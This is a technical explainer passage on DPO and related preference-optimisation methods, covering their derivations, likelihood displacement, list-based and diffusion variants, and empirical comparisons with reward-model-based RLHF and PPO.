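Developers who already have labelled pairs do not need a judge or a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs, much like a classifier. It needs only the policy and a frozen reference policy, and the policy generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a simpler way to reach the same optimum as RLHF.

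### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

The KL-penalised objective has the optimum $\pi^{*} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Solving for the reward, as in REBEL's derivation, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term cancels from a reward difference, so the difference between two log-probability ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, can stand for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO then replaces the unknown $\pi^{*}$ with the policy being trained and makes the observed labels as probable as possible:

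$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\hat{r} = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat{r}$ the *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that are more likely under $\pi$ than under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and negative for those that are less likely.

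They also prove that this form loses no generality, because every class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one member that fits it. If $\beta = 1$ and the only possible responses are A, B, C and D, all equally likely under the reference policy, that member gives them rewards of 0.32, 0.22, 0.12 and −1.38. These are the original scores minus 0.88, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

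The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each pair is weighted by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ranking, so a pair counts for less once the policy has learned it. When Rafailov and colleagues trained without this weighting, the model could degenerate into repeating a single word.

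The table follows one pair, with A preferred to D and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Odds of A against D, relative to the reference policy | Implicit reward gap | Loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 4 times higher | 0.14 | 0.626 | 0.47 |
| 24 million times higher | 1.7 | 0.168 | 0.15 |
| $5 \times 10^{21}$ times higher | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes in those probabilities can produce a factor of 24 million. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise each token's probability by about 4% in the preferred response and lower it by about 4% in the rejected one.

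### Why the margin keeps growing

Training should stop at the third row, where the implicit reward gap matches the true gap of 1.7. It would stop there if many judges had compared A with D, because about 15% of them would have chosen D, and their labels would keep the gap from growing further. But preference datasets usually contain one label per pair. If that label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum.

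Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that raising $\beta$ does not solve this. If A always beats D, the optimal policy gives D zero probability for any value of $\beta$. Even when the true preference for A is only 80%, a few labels can easily all favour A, which makes the preference look certain.

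A reward model trained on the same labels has the same loss, so its scores should also grow without bound. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models underfit, which keeps the scores finite and allows the KL penalty to constrain the policy. DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation.

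Their remedy starts from a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the source of the responses in the dataset and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, the Bradley–Terry model turns it into a reward difference and the result is the RLHF objective. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising one from 50% to 91%. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this bound as the reason that IPO's preference term can't overwhelm the KL penalty.

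IPO's loss on a labelled pair is

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, so the odds of A against D should rise by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$ and no further. The loss is REBEL's squared loss with every score gap set to one half. If 84.6% of labels favoured A and the rest favoured D, the best fit would be about 3.5, which would raise the odds by a factor of about 32.

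A fixed target also has a weakness, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies. If the reference policy makes D 1,000 times as likely as A, a policy that meets IPO's target exactly still produces D almost seven times as often as A.

The finite target also hasn't brought clear gains in practice. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the same Llama model, IPO had a length-corrected win rate of 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO had 25.1%. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none beat the original after a correction for multiple tests.

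Choosing better pairs may help more than changing the loss. Developers now often sample several responses, score them with an existing reward model, and give DPO the best and the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this stops working as the number of samples grows from 5 to 200. With 200 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the best with the worst gave a length-corrected win rate of 43.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Pairing the best with a response two standard deviations below the mean score gave 48.1%. The best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. Pairs with nearly equal scores also did badly, and one such combination gave a win rate of 34.6%.

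### From pairs to lists

Choosing one pair from each group discards the other responses. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version of DPO for full rankings, which puts the implicit reward into the Plackett–Luce model and maximises the probability of the observed ranking.

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) shows that most of these losses are among the methods search engines use to rank documents. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) uses the same ranking loss as the Plackett–Luce version of DPO, and ordinary DPO is the logistic loss for a list of two responses.

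To see what a list adds, suppose a judge ranks the four responses A, B, C, D, and training starts with all their implicit rewards at zero. The table gives the initial push on each one, before multiplying by the learning rate and $\beta$.

| Training data | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs, A over B and C over D | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| All six pairs | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
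| The full ranking, with Plackett–Luce | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

With two separate pairs, training pushes B down and C up even though the judge ranked B above C, because the labels don't compare responses across the pairs. Either the full ranking or all six pairs would supply the missing comparisons. Unlike a loss over the six pairs, the Plackett–Luce loss treats each choice as a selection from all the remaining responses, so the update from one choice depends on the current implicit reward of every alternative.

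Neither loss uses the size of the gaps between responses. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 and 0.51, 0.50, 0.49, which an order-only loss treats identically. Their own method, LiPO-λ, keeps the logistic loss for each pair but multiplies it by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+p_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+p_j)}\right|.$$

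Here $\psi_i$ is a response's quality label between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is its current rank by implicit reward. The weight is how much a standard measure of search quality would change if the two responses swapped ranks. It is large when their labels differ a lot and at least one of them is near the top.

Liu and colleagues label each response with its average probability of winning against the group. If a response counts as tied with itself, the labels in the example are 0.61, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.25. When the policy already ranks the responses correctly, the pair A and D gets 22 times the weight of the pair A and B. When the policy wrongly puts D first, the combined weight of the three pairs involving D rises from 0.39 to 0.63. The logistic loss on each pair still keeps falling as its margin grows, so the weights don't set a margin at which to stop.

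Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter policy on eight responses per prompt. LiPO-λ beat DPO, the Plackett–Luce version of DPO and other ranking losses, and it kept improving as the lists got longer. An 11-billion-parameter pairwise model produced the labels, so the results support using a direct loss on lists but don't show that a trained feedback model is unnecessary.

### A finite optimum for lists of images

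Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, which makes the probability of a finished image impractical to compute. The diffusion version of DPO therefore replaces the log-probability ratio with a measure of how much better the trained model removes noise from an image than the reference model does.

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, combine this substitute, $s_i$, with reward scores for a whole list of $N$ images. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, converts the scores into weights that add up to zero and then minimises a loss with a quadratic penalty:

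$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2.$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature. Setting the derivative for each image to zero gives the optimum

$$s_i^{*} = \frac{N w_i}{2\lambda}.$$

If A, B, C and D were images with the usual scores, $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$ would give targets of 0.19, 0.12, 0.06 and −0.37. Doubling $\lambda$ would halve these targets. C gets a positive target because its score is close to those of A and B, whereas both complete sets of ordinal labels in the table above push C down.

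On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, LAIR raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 42.4 to 51.4, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 43.3. LAIR's lead was smaller on the larger SDXL model, where it scored 59.2 and Diffusion-DPO scored 57.2.

Wang and colleagues also trained with less information from the scores. Images from the full method averaged 0.811 on ImageReward, a reward model not used in training, compared with 0.780 when training used only the identity of the best image in each list. Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying the winner. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks lowered the average to 0.579, but it also changed how strongly the weights favour the winner, so this result doesn't isolate the value of the gaps between scores.

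### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss, like REBEL's, can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose A's probability drops from 1% to 0.5% and D's from 1% to 0.01%. The odds of A against D rise 50-fold and the loss falls, but almost 1.5 percentage points of probability move to responses the pair gives no information about.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for this fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss improves. Displacement does harm when the probability goes to worse responses, but it isn't always a fault. In the earlier four-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, C beats D, yet C's probability at the exact optimum falls from 25% to 9% because A and B are better.

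Razin and colleagues showed this with single prompts and one-word answers, averaging each result over ten runs. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

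A language model stores a vector for each word it can output. In their explanation, training on a pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share.

A toy example shows the effect. Each response is a vector whose first number represents agreement and whose second represents emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.2, −1). A step in that direction changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 0.2, −0.2 and −1.24. This raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

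For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. Displacement caused Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate to fall from 74.4% to 33.4% when it was trained to refuse unsafe requests. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented this more effectively than adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the preferred response.

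IPO has the same problem, because a finite target for the difference doesn't determine either probability. Razin and colleagues observed similar displacement with IPO in the one-word experiments, and their analysis also covers REBEL.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* attributes a different explanation, the *squeezing effect*, to Ren and Sutherland. Lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on whichever token was already most likely at each position. This can happen alongside the similarity effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement is especially harmful in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct.

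Later work confirms that the decline can persist. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on both training and test data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. The paper proposes an alternative, SquaredPO, which strengthens the pull towards the reference policy when a preferred response loses probability. This cut the figure to 4.21%.

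Some reported cases of displacement are milder. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, DPO's implicit reward for preferred responses rose early and then fell to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses fell to about −25. Because the reward for preferred responses was still positive, they remained more likely than under the reference policy, although they had lost part of their earlier gain.

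DPO can still have side effects when the decline is prevented. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, adding an imitation term largely prevented the decline, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target.

### When DPO matches reward-based training

Yang and colleagues challenge the derivation's main selling point, that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. For any policy, let $\delta_{\pi} = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when the policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The optimum of the RLHF objective satisfies

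$$\delta_{\pi^{*}} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Their theorem says that the two methods are equivalent if and only if $\delta_{\pi^{*}} > 0$ for every pair in the data, or

$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

In words, the reference policy must not favour the rejected response so strongly that the reward gap can't overcome it.

As a counterexample, suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 5% and D a probability of 50%, and $\beta = 1$. Then $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -2.3$, which violates the condition because the reward gap is only 1.7. The RLHF optimum raises the odds of A against D by a factor of 5.5, so D remains 1.8 times as likely as A. DPO trained on a single label preferring A to D keeps raising the odds beyond this point.

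On the way, DPO passes through policies that favour A more than the reference policy did but still make D more likely than A. Yang and colleagues call this region the *undesirable solution space*. The weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 by the time A and D are equally likely, so training can slow down and end before the policy leaves this region.

The low loss in that region is a real problem, but the "only if" part of the theorem is weaker than it sounds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^{*}}$. Their proof shows that DPO's loss can keep falling past the RLHF optimum when the label is fixed, but the same argument applies to pairs that satisfy the condition. If labels instead follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, about 15% of them favour D in the counterexample, and DPO's loss is lowest at the RLHF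 optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this equivalence without any such condition on the reference policy. The two optima differ mainly because of the fixed labels that motivated IPO.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$. That figure depends on the scale of the rewards. Their average reward gap divided by $\beta$ was 0.20, so the average gap was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means judges choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. The true gaps are probably larger, but violations would remain common because $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7. If every gap were 1.7 and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ followed a normal distribution, roughly a third of pairs would violate the condition.

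Their repair, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for large $\delta_{\pi}$ to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this subtracts a margin inside DPO's logistic function:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta(\delta_{\pi} - \delta_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right).$$

In the counterexample, $\gamma = 0.05$ gives a margin of 1.1. With Bradley–Terry labels, the best policy then makes A about 1.6 times as likely as D. With one fixed label, there is still no finite optimum, but the weight when A and D are equally likely is 0.23 instead of 0.09. Whole responses often have probabilities below $10^{-50}$, which would make the margin extremely large, so a practical version has to rescale the probabilities.

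On Arena-Hard, CPO had a win rate of 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues weakened the reference policy by training it on rejected responses. CPO then had length-corrected win rates of 24% to 28% on AlpacaEval 2, against 15% to 17% for DPO.

These results are better evidence that CPO works than that the explanation for it is right. A simpler fix replaced every negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero, so that DPO would measure progress from a policy with no preference for the rejected response. With the ordinary reference policy, this fix reached 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same evaluator, so CPO's margin must do more than correct the reference policy's mistakes.

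### Scoring candidates and fitting a distribution

*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, April 2026) takes a middle course, keeping the reward model but replacing reinforcement learning with a direct fit. It scores a fixed set of candidate responses and gives each one a target share of probability $q_i$ proportional to $p_i\,e^{\eta r_i/\tau}$, where $p_i$ is the candidate's current share, $r_i$ its reward, $\eta$ a step size and $\tau$ a temperature. This is the same reweighting as in REBEL's exact solution. The policy then trains to match these shares by minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. If A, B, C and D start with equal shares and $\eta/\tau = 1$, the targets match the RLHF optimum for $\beta = 1$.

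Each update therefore has a finite target that reflects the size of the score gaps. The target also depends on those gaps being right, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is more sensitive to poorly calibrated rewards than one that uses only their order. The method doesn't rule out likelihood displacement either. The shares only compare the candidates with one another, so all of them could lose probability to responses outside the set.

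The evidence so far is slight. Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, with three random seeds. They measured how often the model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the preferred response than to the rejected one in unseen pairs. The rate was 56.0% for DDO-RM and 52.4% for DPO, compared with 50% for guessing. Each prompt had only two candidates, so the experiment didn't test longer lists. DDO-RM also had a reward model to learn from and DPO did not, so Zhang and colleagues call PPO with the same reward model the fairer comparison.

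## Does a separately trained reward model improve the result?

Most experiments comparing DPO with reward-based training, including the DDO-RM experiment, mix the effect of the reward model with other differences. Developers can use the same set of human preference judgements to fit a reward model and then train the policy on its scores, or to fit the policy directly. The reward model learns only from those judgements, so it can't provide more information about people's preferences than they contain. Using it to score new responses adds no human judgements.

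*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) proves that training a separate reward model and optimising the policy directly on preferences lead to the same policy under two idealised conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of reward functions, and training must find the exact optimum at every stage. The result holds for any number of comparisons. Any difference in practice must therefore come from a mismatch between the two models or from imperfect training.

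### Error bounds for the two routes

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study a mismatch in size. In their simplified setting, the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the response. The policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, apart from the normalising constant. With $n$ comparisons and true rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy falls short of the best possible reward by roughly

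$$\text{RLHF:}\;\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO:}\;\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features. The first term comes from the KL penalty, and RLHF can reduce it by lowering $\beta$. DPO can't lower $\beta$ very far, because its second term grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The best $\beta$ for DPO is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes the second term about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ as well.

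Suppose judges care about 10 features of a response, a policy takes 1,000 features to describe, and there are 100,000 comparisons. The second term is then 0.01 for RLHF. For DPO, the best $\beta$ is 0.1 and the second term is also 0.1. DPO would need 10 million comparisons to reduce the second term to 0.01.

Nika and colleagues also suggest that when $d_R = d_P$, RLHF does better with little data and DPO does better with plenty, because for a fixed $\beta$ the DPO term shrinks faster as $n$ grows. But if both models use the same features and the reference policy belongs to the same family, this difference can't be real. DPO is then the same logistic regression as reward modelling, with the weights divided by $\beta$, so both methods give the same policy. Their finding that a reward with few features takes less data to learn is more useful.

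This advantage can reverse if the reward model is too simple. If the closest reward it can express is wrong by up to 0.05, RLHF can be left with an extra error of up to 0.1, however many comparisons people provide. DPO's extra error shrinks towards zero as the data grow and $\beta$ falls, provided that the policy can still express the optimum.

### The argument from simple rewards

The reward model is often as large as the policy, so neither route has an advantage in parameter count. Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward model can still be easier to learn, because large networks tend to learn a simple rule when one fits the data. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every square.

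If judging responses is simpler than producing them, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward. The second stage then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO-style training would match RLHF if developers could limit it to the same policies, but they know of no practical way to do this without first training a reward model.

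They tested the argument on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models, using the DPO loss throughout so that the optimiser couldn't explain any difference. They trained the reward model on the same comparisons as offline DPO, starting from the same checkpoint with one linear layer added. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them, and trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the human data.

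The argument predicts that the gap should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, producing a summary should be about as easy as judging one. An online round improved the offline DPO policy's win rate by only about one point.
- **ROUGE-L.** This metric counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human reference summary. A judge needs to know the reference, and a writer who knows it can simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement.

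Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers the short ones better. Under ROUGE-L, a reward model would have to memorise a reference for every prompt, so the learned scores may have been poor. In another experiment, reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as models of the policy's size, which supports the idea that summaries are easy to judge.

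### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

Swamy and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on unseen comparisons than an explicit reward model trained on the same data. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of learning to generate responses.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation. An implicit reward model only has to make correct answers more likely, relative to incorrect ones, than they were before. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.2 requires raising the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never write one that is correct.

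They confirmed this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters recognised valid routes in unseen networks with 99.3% accuracy when trained as an implicit reward model and 98.0% when trained as an explicit one. The implicit model didn't produce any valid routes itself.

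Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. Training an explicit reward model raises the score of any response whose internal vector is similar to the preferred one's, so a paraphrase usually scores higher too. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each word, and making one word more likely can make its synonyms less likely because they are alternatives for the same place in the sentence.

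For example, if responses are one word long and the internal vectors are fixed, training on "Yes" over "No" changes only the output vectors of those two words. The odds between "Sure" and "Never" don't change, so their implicit rewards remain equal. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the vector for "Sure" resembles the one for "Yes".

With longer responses, the implicit reward can even rank the worse response higher. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were only about 2% accurate.

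They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two public datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked two responses correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
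| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards were much more accurate than implicit rewards when the wording was new. However, implicit rewards were almost ten points more accurate when the task changed from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why. An explicit reward model therefore isn't always the safer choice for prompts unlike its training data.

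### Comparisons of PPO and DPO

Three studies from 2024 compared the two approaches on language models. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO, DPO and iterative DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran PPO and DPO on the same comparisons from five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each.

| Study | Policy | Measure | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
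|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Score from an outside reward model on HH-RLHF | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama, 34 billion | Programming contest problems solved | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2, 13 billion | Average over 11 benchmarks and five datasets | 57.7 | – | 58.4 |

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The difference was much larger in programming, but PPO's reward there came from running the code on test cases, so that result isn't evidence about learned reward models. The model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset wrote many meaningless snippets, although it had solved 15.2% of the problems before this training.

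Ivison and colleagues provide the better test of the two routes. PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the reasoning gain.

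In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO's loss for both online and offline training, so the difference between PPO and DPO did not affect the comparison. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset, while the online version trained on the policy's own responses, labelled by a model trained on the same dataset. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally did better on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so the tuning favoured the offline method.

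Tang and colleagues also found that the offline policies were better than the online ones at classifying which of two responses people prefer, but wrote worse responses. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a policy writes, and the lower accuracy of implicit rewards can't by itself explain why DPO policies do worse.

### Separating the reward model from fresh samples

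Offline DPO lacks at least two features of PPO that people often treat as one, an explicit reward model and training on fresh responses from the current policy. Online DPO has both but keeps DPO's loss, so comparing it with PPO shows how much of the performance gap remains. On HH-RLHF, the iterative version that Xu and colleagues tested closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO in reward-model score. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers still beat iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%.

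A developer can collect new responses after every update, every few hundred updates, or never. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the settings between the two extremes "semi-online" DPO.

Moving from offline to online DPO still changes two things at once, the responses and the source of the labels. One of the experiments by Swamy and colleagues comes close to separating them. They built a dataset entirely from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, and trained both a reward model and an offline DPO policy on it. They then ran online DPO in two ways:

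| Starting point for online DPO | Responses that the reward model labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original policy | The same kind as in the dataset | About the same as offline DPO |
| The offline DPO policy | New ones from the improved policy | Better than offline DPO |

In the first case, replacing GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's did not noticeably help. The reward model became useful once the policy had changed and was writing new, unlabelled summaries. The original TL;DR comparisons include summaries from many other models, which helps explain why online DPO had a large advantage there from the start.

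Fresh samples can also help without a learned reward model. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, with labels from an outside scoring procedure called an oracle. It measured quality by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the target structure. With 1,000 oracle calls, online DPO averaged 0.708. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many calls it used. With 100 calls, the two methods scored almost the same. The experiment covered a single protein, but both methods used the same source of labels, so it isolates the effect of fresh samples better than the language-model studies do.

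The result still depends on the quality of the labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tested online DPO on a 3-billion-parameter policy, with a fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter language model as the labeller. The results were much worse than with a dedicated reward model of about the same size.

Accurate labels on fresh samples aren't always enough either. When Xu and colleagues used test cases to label a model's own programs, iterative DPO made the model worse at all three sizes they tried. PPO, using the same test cases, improved the two larger models. Fresh samples and a better source of labels therefore can't explain PPO's advantage on difficult programming problems.

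Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because one could in theory compute a reward model's optimal policy without sampling. But that calculation would have to cover every possible response, so in practice a developer has to sample to find out which responses score well. Swamy and colleagues also nearly tripled the number of training prompts for online DPO, which hardly improved the result. This suggests that adding more samples doesn't help much, but it doesn't test whether samples from the current policy are better than old ones.

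### What each side must concede

The benefit of a separately trained reward model is often small compared with the effect of the data. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets, a much larger difference than the gap between DPO and PPO.

Better reward models also tend to improve the trained policy only slightly. When Ivison and colleagues increased their reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the gain from best-of-$N$ selection over the starting policy rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but the score of the policy trained with PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mix of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy scored slightly lower, at 61.6. Hou and colleagues likewise found that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training.

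PPO is also easy to get wrong. With a small batch and no normalisation of advantages, it cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues raised the rate to 44.4% by normalising advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference policy. Comparing DPO with a poorly tuned PPO could easily favour DPO.

DPO and RLHF share an optimum in theory, but that doesn't guarantee equal results. On TL;DR, a second pass through the human comparisons improved the policy less than one round of online DPO with a reward model trained on those same comparisons. Likelihood displacement can also shift probability to responses outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses and none to a third. If the only label favours the first response over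 the second, any policy that assigns the second zero probability minimises DPO's loss, even if it assigns the third 90%. PPO's KL penalty rules this out in the example because it applies to the responses the policy generates. A real language model assigns every response some probability, so the penalty only discourages such a shift.

Sampling new responses makes up for much of DPO's disadvantage on chat and summarisation. However, it requires generating text during training and labelling it, usually with a reward model or a judge, so DPO loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive. It still avoids PPO's value network, but so do RLOO and GRPO.

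## Do relative rewards make reinforcement learning more stable?

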